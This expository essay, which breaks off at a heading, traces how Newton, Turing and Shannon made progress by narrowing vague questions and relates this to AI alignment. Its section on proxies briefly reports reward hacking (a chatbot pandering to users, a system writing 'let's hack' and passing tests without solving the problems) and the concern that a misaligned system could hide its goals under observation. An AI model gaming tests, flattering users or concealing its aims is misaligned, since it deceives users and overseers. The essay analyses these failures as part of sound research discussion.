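# Formal theories that succeeded by narrowing their question, and what they suggest about AI alignment

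## What narrowing a question means

Researchers sometimes make progress on a vague question by swapping it for an exact one that covers less ground. Isaac Newton's law of gravitation is an old example. People had long wondered what makes heavy things fall and what holds the planets in their orbits, and Newton answered with a formula. In modern notation, two bodies of mass $m_1$ and $m_2$ at a distance $r$ attract each other with a force

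$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where $G$ is a constant that physicists have to measure. Double one of the masses and the force doubles. Double the distance and it falls to a quarter. With this law and his laws of motion, Newton could account for the paths of planets and comets and for the tides. He could not account for why bodies attract each other at all.

Newton openly acknowledged this in the *General Scholium*, the closing essay he added to the second edition of his *Principia* in 1713. He wrote that he had explained the heavens and the sea by the power of gravity but had not found the cause of that power. He knew that the cause reaches to the very centres of the Sun and the planets, that it depends on how much matter a body contains (a mechanical push would depend on the body's surface), and that it weakens with the square of the distance at least as far out as Saturn. Beyond that,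 he wrote, "I frame no hypotheses." The historian Alexandre Koyré preferred "feign" to "frame" because Newton used that word in a parallel passage in English, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Newton's Philosophy*. "Feign" does seem to fit better, since Newton objected to making up a cause but never doubted that there was one. In a letter of early 1693 to the theologian Richard Bentley, quoted in Merz (1906), he called it an absurdity that one body should act on another through a vacuum with nothing in between. He wrote that gravity must have some agent behind it, but he left his readers to decide whether that agent was material or immaterial.

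The German philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz thought this wasn't good enough, and he had a case by the standards of the time. Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* describes how seventeenth-century science had only just rejected explanations like "the stone falls because its nature drives it downward". Molière had mocked a doctor who explained that opium puts people to sleep by its dormitive potency. A respectable explanation now had to use the size, shape, position and motion of small particles, which act on each other only by contact. An attraction with no push behind it seemed like a return to the old kind of explanation. In a letter that appeared in a weekly paper in May 1712, Leibniz called gravity without a mechanism an "unreasonable occult quality". Four years later, in the *Exchange of papers between Leibniz and Clarke*, his dispute with Newton's defender Samuel Clarke,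 he argued that an attraction which nothing in the nature of created things can explain must be either a perpetual miracle or a fiction.

Clarke replied that by "attraction" Newton's side meant only the effect and its measured laws, whatever the cause might be. He added that anyone who could find a mechanical cause would have the thanks of the learned world. Newton drafted his own answer, which the Newton Project, an online edition of his papers, has published. He wrote that a person can understand how the wheels of a clock drive one another without knowing why the weight that powers it falls. He also pointed out that nobody had explained inertia mechanically, yet nobody called it a miracle. Leibniz was right that Newton had left the cause of attraction unexplained, but that was no evidence against the law, as Clarke and Newton argued.

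For a while, many of the *Principia*'s admirers kept looking for a mechanism for gravity, and some critics rejected the theory for lacking one. By the middle of the eighteenth century, on Kuhn's account, almost everyone had instead accepted gravity as an innate property of matter. Einstein recalled in *Ether and the Theory of Relativity* (1922) that it became customary to treat Newton's law as an axiom with no deeper explanation. His own general theory of relativity took up part of the dropped question of how gravity works. The European Space Agency explains in *Spacetime curvature* (2015) that massive bodies curve spacetime, the four-dimensional combination of space and time, and that this curvature influences how bodies move. Gravity therefore no longer has to act directly across empty space, although the theory gives no deeper reason why matter curves spacetime.

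The *informal notion* is the vague concept that a question starts from. In this story it is gravity as people understood it before Newton, which was whatever pulls things down, including how hard it pulls and by what means. The *formal definition* is the exact mathematical concept that replaces the informal notion. Newton's formula is strictly a law, but Clarke made it nearly a definition when he said that "attraction" meant only the measured tendency. The *omitted part* is whatever the formal definition leaves out of the informal notion, which here is the cause. *Narrowing* means adopting a formal definition that covers only part of the informal notion. More recent cases are Alan Turing's definition of computability, which settles which functions a procedure can compute but not what a procedure is, and Claude Shannon's theory of information, which leaves out meaning.

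### Narrowing, idealization and error

Narrowing is easy to confuse with two other ways a theory can fall short, and the *General Scholium* contains an example of each.

Narrowing a question differs from idealization, which keeps the question and simplifies the answer. Newton observed that a bit of down and a piece of solid gold fall at the same speed in the vacuum Robert Boyle made with his air pump. A physicist who ignores air when calculating how fast an object falls is still answering that question, and can add air resistance back in to get a more accurate answer for a feather in an ordinary room. Newton's law of gravitation, by contrast, leaves out the question of what causes the force. Calculating the force between the Earth and the Moon more precisely doesn't reveal its cause.

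The other is plain error. René Descartes and his followers had explained the planets' motion by vortices, whirlpools of fine matter that carry the planets round the Sun. This theory supplied the sort of cause that Leibniz wanted, without narrowing the question, but it was false. Newton argued that a vortex could not match the planets' motions. The line from the Sun to a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times as the planet's distance changes. For a vortex to carry the planet this way, the period of each layer must grow as the square of its distance from the Sun, $T \propto r^2$. But the periods of different planets grow more slowly, as $T \propto r^{3/2}$, and the same vortex can't do both. Comets are further evidence against vortices, because they cross the heavens in every direction with no sign that a current is dragging them along.

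So how much of a question a theory addresses is separate from whether its answer is right. Newton's law of gravity arguably addresses only part of its question and gets some of that part wrong. It gives good predictions only when the relative speeds are small compared with the speed of light (and under a few other conditions). Many physicists and philosophers conclude that it is a special case of Einstein's theory and was never wrong within its range. Kuhn disagreed. He argued that the equations relativity gives at low speeds look like Newton's, but the "mass" in them is Einstein's, which can turn into energy, whereas Newton's is always conserved. On his view, nobody can accept Einstein's theory without admitting that Newton was wrong. Both sides are disputing what Newton asserted. Even if his law had been exact at every speed, it would not have explained what causes gravity.

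### What can happen to the omitted part

After a narrowing, four things can happen to whatever the formal definition left out.

1. It proves irrelevant to the use. A person who wants to predict the tides needs the strength and direction of the pull, and the cause makes no difference to the answer. "To us it is enough," Newton wrote, that gravity exists and acts according to the laws he had given. Letting go of the question can even help. Kuhn credits the new tolerance for unexplained attractions with letting eighteenth-century researchers study electrical action at a distance in its own right. That is how they came to recognize charging by induction, which in turn gave Benjamin Franklin the key to the Leyden jar, an early device for storing charge.

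2. A later theory recovers it. General relativity did this for part of Newton's question. Kuhn has a second case, from chemistry. Before the late eighteenth century, chemists were supposed to explain why substances have the qualities they have, and they did it with a few "principles" such as phlogiston, which they thought all metals contained and which explained why metals are so alike. Antoine Lavoisier's reform threw the principles out and the explanations went with them. For much of the nineteenth century nobody held it against a chemical theory that it couldn't explain the qualities of compounds. Then quantum mechanics arrived, and chemists went back to explaining colour and state of aggregation, with great success.

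3. It stays open. James Clerk Maxwell's theory treated light as an electromagnetic wave but gave no account of the medium that carries the wave, and at first many physicists rejected it for that reason. Eventually they stopped asking, and talked about an electrical "displacement" without specifying what was being displaced. Kuhn thought that someone might yet find out.

4. It returns as a source of failure. People rely on the formal definition, and the thing it left out is what hurts them.

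These outcomes can change. In 1850 a physicist could reasonably have put the cause of gravity under the first or third heading, and by 1920 it belonged at least partly under the second. It has never belonged under the fourth, because Newton's formula only describes the planets and has no effect on how they move. But when someone is trying to satisfy a formal definition, the definition affects what they do, and they may seek out cases where it gives the wrong answer.

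### Alignment, proxies and Goodhart's law

Schools are an everyday example. A government may want children to learn more, but learning is hard to measure, so officials count exam passes. In England they used to count how many pupils got at least a C in their GCSEs, the exams taken at about sixteen, and many schools responded by concentrating on pupils on the border between a D and a C. That is a sensible way to raise the count, but it does little for a child who is heading for a B or one with no hope of a C.

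The count of passes is a *proxy*, a measurable or definable stand-in for what people really want, and the two can differ. *Optimization pressure* is how hard a person, an attacker or an AI system searches for whatever scores best. When little depends on the count, the pressure is low and the count is probably a decent guide to how much children are learning. The pressure becomes high once headteachers' jobs depend on it. *Goodhart's law* says that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made the point about monetary policy in 1975.

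Nobody in the example has to cheat. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) sums up years of work on AI systems in similar terms: the gap between proxy and goal widens as optimization pressure rises, and it is a property of the proxy, whatever the optimizer intends. Goodhart's law describes a tendency, though, and has exceptions. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) considers the case where the score differs from the true value by a random error. If extremely good outcomes are more common than extremely large errors, picking the highest scores keeps leading to better outcomes. If extremely large errors are more common, the top scores come mostly from error. Searching further is then useless, and in the worst cases it makes the real outcome worse.

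AI developers constantly depend on proxies, because training reinforces whatever scores well on some measure. Rogero's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) gives two examples. User ratings stand in for helpful conversation, and passing automatic tests stands in for working code. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* describes failures of both. A chatbot trained on users' approval can learn to pander to their opinions, and one system wrote "let's hack" and then produced programs that passed the tests without solving the problems.

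*Alignment* means making AI systems pursue what people intend or value. This notion is very informal, and less clear than gravity was, since researchers don't agree on what it covers. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, identify three ideals that go by this name. Some researchers want systems that reliably do the tasks people give them. Others want systems that don't create or worsen harmful trends in society. A third group wants to ensure that a very capable future system doesn't pursue its own aims and take control. These ideals can conflict. A model that makes up fewer facts is better by the first ideal, but a researcher worried about takeover may object that it is more competent and no safer. Jha and colleagues also ask their field to distinguish the ideal from the "alignment proxies" researchers use in experiments.

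Alignment research has already narrowed its question. According to the Singapore AI Safety Institute, a common definition of alignment covers an AI's goals, values and behaviour, but most current research deals only with behaviour, because scientists still largely don't know what coherent goals or values today's systems have, if any. Newton had a similar excuse with gravity, whose effects he could measure but whose cause he didn't understand. The excuse may be a good one here too, but some of the researchers concerned with AI takeover expect a capable system with the wrong objective to hide it until people can no longer interfere. If they're right, a system with very bad goals could behave well under observation, and research that deals only with behaviour would leave out the dangerous part.

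### Two questions

Whether a narrowed theory counts as a success depends on the purpose, and a theory could succeed for one purpose and fail for another. Newton's law is one of the great achievements of science, but it left Leibniz's question unanswered. Kuhn thought that no external standard could settle such a dispute, because no theory solves every problem and rival schools disagree about which problems matter more. That may be too pessimistic, since a navigator with a tide table has a fairly clear standard, and Newton's law meets it.

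The other question is whether *formalized alignment*, a mathematical definition of all or part of alignment about which people can prove theorems, would be a success of this kind. An optimist can point out that narrowing has worked before in cases that looked harder, and that an exact account of part of the problem is better than a vague account of all of it. The main reason for doubt is a claim that Eliezer Yudkowsky made in 2009 and that *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) restates. It says that if an accurate description of human values is changed slightly and the world is optimized for the changed version, the result will be worth little by the original values. Newton could predict the tides while leaving out the cause of gravity, but if values are fragile in this way, a definition of alignment with a comparable omission might give a powerful system a precise description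 of the wrong goal.

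## Computability from 1928: replacing "effective procedure"

In a 1928 logic textbook, the German mathematicians David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann identified "the main problem of mathematical logic" as finding a method that determines, for any formula of first-order logic (the logic of "and", "not", "every" and "some"), whether it is provable. Logicians still call this the *Entscheidungsproblem*, German for "decision problem". Mathematicians can state much of their subject in first-order logic, so such a method would settle, at least in principle, whether a conjecture follows from a given finite list of axioms, without anyone having to think of a proof.

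Hilbert had some reason for optimism because he already had such a method for propositional logic, the part of logic without "every" and "some". The best-known such method is the truth table, which checks every combination of true and false for the letters in a formula. It shows that "A implies A" is provable, because it is true whether A is true or false, and that "A and not A" isn't, because it is false in both cases. Hilbert and Ackermann wrote that they expected a computational treatment of all of first-order logic too. They cut that sentence from the 1938 edition because Alonzo Church and Alan Turing had by then proved that no such method exists.

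The informal notion here is an *effective procedure* or effective method. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), a method is effective if it meets four conditions:

1. It consists of a finite number of exact instructions.
2. It produces the result in a finite number of steps, if the person following it makes no mistakes.
3. A human being can carry it out, at least in principle, with only paper and pencil.
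4. It demands no insight, intuition or ingenuity from that person.

The fourth condition is the vague one. If someone had found a decision method, the vagueness wouldn't have mattered, since logicians could have looked at it and agreed that it was mechanical, as they did with truth tables. But to prove that no method exists, logicians needed a definition that covered every possible method, including those nobody had thought of yet.

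### Church's definition and Gödel's doubts

Church, an American logician, proposed a definition of "effectively calculable" in 1936 for functions that take positive integers to positive integers. Questions about provability can be expressed as such functions, because a logician can number the formulas and let one number stand for "provable" and another for "not provable". Church proposed that the effectively calculable functions are the *recursive* ones, which are built from very simple functions, such as adding one, by a few fixed rules. He also gave a version in the lambda calculus, a notation in which all calculation is repeated substitution. Church and his student Stephen Kleene proved that both versions define the same functions.

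In November 1935 Church wrote to Kleene that Kurt Gödel, the leading logician of the time, regarded the lambda version as "thoroughly unsatisfactory".

Church's argument was that a calculation proceeds in steps, and if each step is recursive, then so is the function that the whole calculation computes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computability and the Church-Turing Thesis* reports the philosopher Wilfried Sieg's complaint that Church never argued that each step must be recursive. Robin Gandy, a student of Turing's, sharpened the objection by pointing out that mathematicians might one day come up with a new kind of rule whose basic steps are not recursive. Church had dealt with a similar worry in a letter to the Polish logician Józef Pepis. He wrote that a calculable function that wasn't recursive would require "an utterly new principle of logic", because no system of logic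 known to him could prove all of its values. This is fairly strong evidence, but only about the logic that people had invented by then.

### Turing's analysis of a person calculating

Turing was 23 when he submitted his own answer. In 1936 a "computer" was a person who did calculations for a living, and Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, started from what such a person can do. His argument goes roughly like this:

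1. *Paper.* The person writes symbols on paper, which we may imagine divided into squares like a child's arithmetic book. Using two dimensions is convenient but never necessary, so a long strip one square wide will do.
2. *Finitely many symbols.* With infinitely many symbols, some would differ so slightly that nobody could tell them apart. Nothing is lost, because the person can string symbols together, as we do with digits.
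3. *Bounded observation.* There is a limit to how many squares the person can take in at once. Turing pointed out that nobody can see at a glance whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same number.
4. *Finitely many states of mind.* The reason is the same as for symbols, since infinitely many states would include some that are too alike to keep separate. A person who needs to remember more can write it down.
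5. *Local changes.* We can split the work into steps so small that each one alters at most one symbol, on a square the person is looking at, or moves the person's attention by at most some fixed number of squares.
6. *No choice.* The person's state of mind and the symbols in view determine the next step.

Turing anticipated the objection to the fifth point that a person can jump straight to a distant square by recognizing its label, much as readers of a paper look up a theorem by its number. He replied that this works only for short labels. A reader looking for Theorem 157767733443477 has to compare the numbers figure by figure in a series of small steps, perhaps ticking the figures off in pencil. For readers who didn't like talk of states of mind, he also described a person who does one step at a sitting, leaves a note explaining how to continue, then goes away and forgets everything. The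 note replaces the state of mind, and it consists of symbols on paper like the rest of the work.

If this is right, a very simple machine can do the person's work. It has a strip of tape, a finite number of internal states, and a table that lists what to do for each combination of state and scanned symbol. We now call such a machine a Turing machine.

Gödel accepted Turing's analysis and later called it "most satisfactory". Church wrote in a review that Turing's version made it immediately evident that the definition matched the ordinary notion of effectiveness. Church had assumed that the steps were simple in a technical sense, whereas Turing gave reasons why a person's steps have to be simple. Turing also proved that his machines compute exactly the functions that Church had picked out, so the definition Gödel accepted was equivalent to Church's, which he had rejected.

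Gödel later had second thoughts. *What is the Church-Turing Thesis?* (Boker and Dershowitz, 2022) quotes his remark that the mind constantly develops, so the number of its distinguishable states might grow without limit during a procedure. Kleene answered that an algorithm is something one mathematician can describe completely to another before anyone uses it. This seems right for Hilbert's purposes, because a method that works only if the user's mind keeps developing would fail the condition about insight.

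### One small machine, and one that cannot exist

Turing's first example of a machine prints 0 and 1 alternately for ever. It has four states, and its table has four rows:

| State | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| b | print 0, move right | c |
| c | move right | e |
| e | print 1, move right | f |
| f | move right | b |

The machine starts in state b on a blank tape. It prints 0 and moves right, skips a square, prints 1 and moves right, and skips another square. It is now on the fifth square and back in state b, so it repeats these steps. (Turing usually left every other square free for rough work, which this machine doesn't need.) This machine never needs to read the tape, but most machines do. One that adds numbers, for example, needs separate rows for reading a 3 and a 9.

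Turing then showed how to code any table as a whole number. The table above becomes a 47-digit number beginning 3133253117. One machine can therefore take another machine's table as its input, and Turing designed a *universal machine* that reads any machine's table and does what that machine would do. The coding also led him to a problem that no machine can solve.

The textbook version of this problem is about halting. Some machines eventually stop and others run for ever, and it would be useful to know in advance which will happen. Suppose, then, that there is a machine $H$ that takes the table of any machine $M$ and any input, always finishes, and correctly prints "halts" or "runs for ever". We could use it to build another machine, $D$, which works as follows:

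1. $D$ takes the table of a machine $M$ and uses $H$ to find out whether $M$ halts when its input is its own table.
2. If $H$ prints "halts", $D$ goes into an endless loop.
3. If $H$ prints "runs for ever", $D$ halts.

So for every machine $M$,

$$D \text{ halts on } M \iff M \text{ does not halt on } M.$$

If we run $D$ on its own table, so that $M$ is $D$, then $D$ halts if and only if it does not halt. This is a contradiction, so $H$ cannot exist. Logicians call this a diagonal argument. If we list all machines down the side of a grid and their tables along the top in the same order, the diagonal shows what each machine does on its own table. $D$ does the opposite in every case, so it differs from every machine on the list.

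Turing's own proof is slightly different, because he wanted his machines to go on printing digits for ever. He called a machine that does this "circle-free". He supposed that a test for this exists, and described a machine that goes through the whole numbers in order, tests whether each one codes a circle-free machine, and copies out the first digit of the first such machine's output, the second digit of the second's, and so on. Eventually it reaches its own number. To continue, it has to find a digit of its own output, and the instructions for finding that digit amount to "find this digit and write it down". It gets stuck there, so it is not circle-free. But if the test exists, the machine must be circle-free, because every stage of its work is finite. This is a contradiction, so the test cannot exist.

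Turing derived from this that no machine can determine, for every machine, whether that machine will ever print a 0. He also showed how to write, for any machine, a formula of first-order logic that is provable if and only if the machine ever prints a 0. A machine that could decide which formulas are provable could therefore decide which machines print a 0, so no such machine can exist. Church had reached the same conclusion a few months earlier using the lambda calculus.

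### Why the thesis is not an ordinary theorem

Turing had proved that no machine solves Hilbert's problem. Concluding that the method Hilbert asked for does not exist also requires the *Church–Turing thesis*, the claim that the functions people can calculate by an effective method are exactly those that a Turing machine can compute. The thesis replaces an informal notion with a formal definition, and the philosopher Rudolf Carnap later called this kind of replacement explication.

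Half of the thesis is easy to show. A machine's table is a list of exact instructions that a person with paper and pencil can follow without any insight, so whatever a machine computes has an effective method. The other half is that a machine can compute whatever any effective method, known or unknown, computes. Any argument for this has to start by describing effective methods, and someone who doubts the thesis can reject the description. Turing wrote that all such arguments are bound to be, fundamentally, appeals to intuition. Church had presented his version as a definition, and the logician Emil Post, who had come up with almost the same machine as Turing, criticized Church for it. Post thought it was a hypothesis, and that calling it a definition "blinds us to the need of its continual verification".

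Recursive functions, the lambda calculus, Turing's machines, Post's systems and modern programming languages start from different ideas but all give the same set of functions, which is hard to see as a coincidence. Still, everyone who proposed these definitions might have overlooked the same thing, and logicians have been too narrow before. In 1923 Thoralf Skolem introduced the *primitive recursive* functions, and for some time people thought these were all the computable ones. In 1928 Ackermann, Hilbert's co-author, found a function that anyone can calculate by following rules but that is not primitive recursive. Nobody has produced a convincing counterexample of that kind to the Church–Turing thesis since 1936.

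Some logicians think that one can do better than this and prove the thesis from axioms. Around 2000 Yuri Gurevich proposed three postulates about any algorithm that works one step at a time:

- An algorithm has a set of states and a rule that leads from each state to the next.
- Its states are mathematical structures described in one fixed vocabulary, and only the structure matters, so replacing the objects in it by others that stand in the same relations makes no difference.
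- At each step, the rule depends on only a bounded part of the state.

These postulates don't yet imply the thesis, because an algorithm could start with an uncomputable function built in and simply look up the answers. In 2008 Nachum Dershowitz and Gurevich closed this gap by restricting the starting data, and proved that a Turing machine can compute whatever satisfies all the postulates. Critics say that this only shifts the dispute, since a doubter can now ask whether the postulates cover every effective method. Another objection is that the argument is circular, because the restriction itself uses recursive functions. Boker and Dershowitz concede this but point to an equivalent version of their own, which requires only that the starting data be finite. The dispute has indeed shifted, but that seems worth something, because a doubter who could once simply object that "effective" is vague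 now has to say which postulate is false.

In *The Decision Problem for Effective Procedures* (2023), the philosopher Nathan Salmón instead tried to prove a theorem about effective procedures without replacing the informal notion with a formal one, such as Turing machines or recursive functions. His theorem is that no effective procedure can determine, for every procedure, whether it is effective. In outline, suppose there were one. Then we could use it to write a new procedure that takes any yes-or-no procedure and checks whether it is effective. If it isn't, the new procedure answers "yes". If it is, the new procedure applies it to itself and gives the opposite answer. Each step would be effective, so the new procedure would be effective too, and when applied to itself it would have to give the opposite of its own answer.

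Salmón doesn't offer a full definition, but he thinks the usual notion can be made fairly precise. He cites one attempt, the philosopher Jack Copeland's four conditions, listed near the start of this section. Salmón's theorem implies that no such list can also serve as a mechanical test. The theorem counts against the common view that the informal notion is too vague for anyone to prove anything about it, although it does not prove the Church–Turing thesis.

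### What the definition leaves out

The Church–Turing thesis is about which *functions* people can calculate. The theory of computability has much less to offer on effective procedures, which are ways of calculating those functions.

Bubble sort and merge sort are two ways to sort a list of, say, a million items. Bubble sort runs through the list repeatedly, swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order, and can need about $n^2/2$ comparisons for $n$ items, or $5 \times 10^{11}$ here. Merge sort splits the list in half, sorts each half in the same way, and merges the results. It needs about $n \log_2 n$ comparisons, or $2 \times 10^7$. On a computer that makes a billion comparisons a second, bubble sort can take over eight minutes, while merge sort takes about a fiftieth of a second. Both produce the same sorted list from any given list, so they compute the same function, and the theory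 does not cover the difference between them.

One could try to add the missing part by defining when two programs express the same algorithm. Requiring only that they compute the same function is too coarse, as the sorting example shows, while requiring identical text is too fine, because adding a comment would make a new algorithm. The logician Richard Shore asked for a definition in between, though he called the problem "probably pie-in-the-sky". Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in *When are two algorithms the same?*, argue that his pessimism was justified and that no exact relation of this kind exists.

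Their first example is Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. One version divides the larger number by the smaller, replaces the larger with the remainder, and repeats. The other, which is closer to what Euclid wrote, keeps subtracting the smaller number from the larger. For 100 and 3, the first takes two divisions and the second takes 35 subtractions. It isn't clear whether they are the same algorithm. Most mathematicians call both Euclid's, but a child who has learned to subtract and not to divide can use only the second. Turing machines don't help settle this. If we write numbers as rows of strokes, the natural way for a Turing machine to divide is by repeated subtraction, and the two versions become the same program.

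A second example comes from how Andreas Blass sorts exam papers. He deals them into piles of three to six, sorts each pile by inserting papers one at a time, and then merges the piles. He chooses the pile size for convenience, and changing it by one hardly seems to give a new algorithm. But if one pile holds all the papers, the method is insertion sort, and if every pile holds one paper, it is merge sort. Most people would call those different algorithms. So "the same algorithm" fails a basic requirement for an exact relation of sameness, that if A is the same as B and B is the same as C, then A is the same as C. Any pile size chosen as the dividing line would be arbitrary. Blass and colleagues also argue that whether two algorithms count as the same depends on the purpose. Two programs that differ only in how much memory they use might count as the same on a large computer and as different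 on a phone.

People have still proposed definitions of an algorithm. Gurevich's postulates amount to one, and he proved that his "abstract state machines" can match, step for step, every algorithm that satisfies them. But step-for-step agreement is a very strict standard of sameness, and the two versions of Euclid's method don't meet it. Yiannis Moschovakis instead defines an algorithm by a system of recursive equations and treats the machines that carry it out as implementations. For merge sort, the main equation defines the sorted version of a list as the merger of its two halves after each is sorted. *Execution traces and reduction sequences* (2023) defines an algorithm as a set of execution traces, the records of what happens when a program runs. Under this definition, two differently written programs that return a true-or-false input unchanged can express the same algorithm. These definitions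 are all exact, but none has become standard the way Turing's has. Gurevich doubts that any definition can cover algorithms in the most general sense.

A more recent idea is to replace the yes-or-no answer with a distance. *A metric on programs computing the same function* (Doubrovinski, 2025) defines a distance between programs using chains of transformations that turn one program into another. Each transformation must leave unchanged what *every* program computes. The distance is the complexity of the most complex transformation in the best available chain. These distances are exact, but in general nobody can compute or even approximate them. They may not match intuition any better, either. Since only the hardest step counts, a long chain of easy steps gives no greater distance than its hardest step alone, and for a fixed number of exam papers insertion sort and merge sort would be close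 together.

Turing's definition also leaves out people who interact with a machine while it runs, and machines that exploit unusual physics. Some computer scientists have argued that an interactive program doesn't compute a function at all. The usual reply is that it computes one in each round, which takes the current state and the latest input and gives a response. Gandy proved in 1980 that discrete machines with a smallest possible part and a maximum signal speed can't compute more than Turing machines, however many parts work at once. His assumptions may not hold for analogue or quantum devices. The philosopher Saul Kripke pointed out that the ratio of the electron's mass to the proton's might, for all anyone knows, have a decimal expansion that no Turing machine can print. If it does, an instrument that had unlimited time and energy and measured the ratio ever more precisely would do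 something a Turing machine can't. These arguments don't bear directly on Turing's claim, which was about a person with paper and pencil.

### Efficiency as a second narrowing

Computability theory also ignores how much time and memory a method needs. By its standards, truth tables solve the decision problem for propositional logic, but a formula with 100 letters has a table of $2^{100}$ rows, which would take about 40 trillion years to check at a billion rows a second. As computers spread, people wanted to know which problems have an *efficient* method, and "efficient" was another informal notion that needed a definition.

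In 1965 Alan Cobham and Jack Edmonds independently proposed what became the standard definition of an efficient method. A method is efficient if it runs in *polynomial time*, meaning that it takes at most $c\,n^k$ steps on inputs of size $n$, for some fixed numbers $c$ and $k$. One advantage of this definition is that if an efficient method uses another efficient method as a part, the result is still efficient. Another is that the choice of machine makes little difference if, as the "extended" Church–Turing thesis asserts, a Turing machine is never more than polynomially slower than any other effective means of computing.

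But the definition can be wrong in both directions. A method that takes $n^{100}$ steps counts as efficient, yet on an input of size 10 it needs $10^{100}$ steps, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A method that takes $2^{n/100}$ steps counts as inefficient, yet it needs only about a thousand steps for an input of size 1,000 and about a billion for one of size 3,000. As the definition implies, the polynomial method eventually takes fewer steps, but only for inputs larger than about 174,000, where both methods need more than $10^{500}$ steps.

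These examples are invented, and the polynomial methods people find for natural problems usually have small exponents. But the simplex method is a real case. George Dantzig devised it in 1947 for planning in the US Air Force, and companies took it up in the early 1950s. It is normally fast, but in 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty constructed problems with $n$ variables on which the original version takes $2^n - 1$ steps, so it is inefficient by the definition. Edmonds had warned in 1965 that it would be a pity if a rigid criterion held back the development of practical algorithms that don't satisfy it.

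A finer version of the same definition compares exponents, and it too can differ from what is efficient in practice. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three of $n$ given numbers add up to zero. The textbook method takes about $n^2$ steps. For decades nobody could lower the exponent, and theorists came to assume that nobody ever would, and used that assumption to argue that many other problems were hard. In October 2026, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted the assumption with a method that takes on the order of $n^{1.9992}$ steps. Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, found the original algorithm, and the two computer scientists then simplified and strengthened it. The result also led to faster methods for a family of related problems, because theorists had already shown how to convert those problems into one another.

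In practice, the gain is tiny. With a million numbers, $n^2$ is 1,000 billion and $n^{1.9992}$ is about 989 billion, which saves roughly one per cent. To halve the work, $n$ would have to be about $10^{376}$. Even these figures are too favourable, because they ignore the constant $c$, which can be enormous for complicated methods. The central theorem of Karingula and Lovett (2026), *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP*, is about multiplying matrices. As stated, it covers only trivial cases unless the matrices have at least $2^{486}$ (about $10^{146}$) rows or columns on their long sides. Karingula and Lovett wanted a simple proof and did not try to get good constants. A different approach could still bring practical gains, and by November Chan, Itakura and colleagues (2026), in *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)*, had one that avoids the matrices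 altogether. But a programmer can't tell from the exponent alone whether to expect such gains.

### Why Hilbert's question was safe

These omissions don't affect the answer to Hilbert's question, because he and Ackermann asked only whether a decision method *exists*. If no machine can decide which formulas are provable, it doesn't matter how long such a machine would take or when two of them would count as the same algorithm.

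The breadth of Turing's definition even helped. It sets no limit on time or tape, so it includes many methods that nobody could ever carry out. This would be a serious fault in a guide to useful methods, but it doesn't weaken a proof that no method exists, because if nothing in the larger class works, nothing in the smaller class does either. The proof would have been undermined if the definition had left out a method a person could follow. Primitive recursion had that fault, and Turing's argument about squares, symbols and states of mind is a reason to think that his definition does not.

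## Information from 1948: a theory without meaning

Turing's definition left out most of what people mean by a procedure, though he never set out to discard anything. Shannon (1948) deliberately discarded part of the informal notion he started with, and said so on the first page of *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*. He was a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, writing about telegraphs, telephones, radio and television. He described the fundamental problem as reproducing at one place, exactly or approximately, a message selected at another. Messages often have meaning, he added, but these "semantic aspects of communication are irrelevant to the engineering problem".

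Shannon set meaning aside because engineers have to design a system before they know what people will send over it. A telegraph line has to work for a birthday greeting, a share price and a string of nonsense. He therefore treated a message as one of a set of possible messages, and his theory uses only those possible messages and their probabilities. It leaves out what a message is about, whether it is true and whether it is useful to the person who gets it, all of which the everyday word "information" also covers.

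### Entropy

If a source picks one of eight equally likely messages, the receiver can identify it with three yes-or-no questions, each of which halves the list, so the choice carries $\log_2 8 = 3$ *bits*. Ralph Hartley, also at Bell, had proposed this logarithmic measure in 1928. It fits the intuition that two punched cards hold twice as much information as one, even though the second card squares the number of possible patterns.

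Most sources produce some messages more often than others. Shannon therefore defined the *entropy* of a source whose messages have probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots, p_n$ as

$$H = -\sum_{i} p_i \log_2 p_i .$$

A message with probability $p$ counts for $-\log_2 p$ bits, which is zero if the message was certain and large if it was unlikely. Entropy is the average of these amounts. Shannon's example is a source that produces four letters:

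| Letter | Probability | $-\log_2 p$ | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1/4 | 2 | 10 |
| C | 1/8 | 3 | 110 |
| D | 1/8 | 3 | 111 |

The entropy is $\tfrac12(1) + \tfrac14(2) + \tfrac18(3) + \tfrac18(3) = 1.75$ bits per letter. A code designed without using the probabilities would need two binary digits for every letter. The code in the table gives common letters shorter codes and averages exactly 1.75 digits per letter. It needs no gaps between letters because no letter's code is the beginning of another's, so 0110100 can only be read as ACBA.

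Shannon proved that no code can average fewer digits than the entropy, and that for any source some code comes as close to it as one likes. His argument relies on long messages. There are $4^{1000} = 2^{2000}$ possible sequences of 1,000 letters, but nearly all the probability belongs to those with about 500 As, 250 Bs, 125 Cs and 125 Ds. There are roughly $2^{1750}$ of these, so the sender can number them using about 1,750 binary digits. The other sequences can have much longer codes because they are too rare to change the average much.

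Shannon also proved that entropy is the only measure, apart from the choice of unit, that meets three reasonable requirements: it varies continuously with the probabilities, it grows with the number of equally likely messages, and when a choice is made in stages, its total is the weighted sum of the entropies of the stages. But he didn't think his theory needed this proof. He wrote that the "real justification" of his definitions would reside in their implications, whereas Turing had defended his own definition by showing how closely it matched a person calculating.

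Shannon applied the same method to English by treating it as a source that produces words with certain probabilities. He generated text by choosing each word according to how often it follows the one before, and got a passage that included "attack on an English writer that the character of this". He estimated that English is about half redundant, partly by deleting letters from a text and seeing whether somebody could restore them. Nothing in the theory refers to what the words mean, although meaning affects which words people put next to each other.

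### Noise and channel capacity

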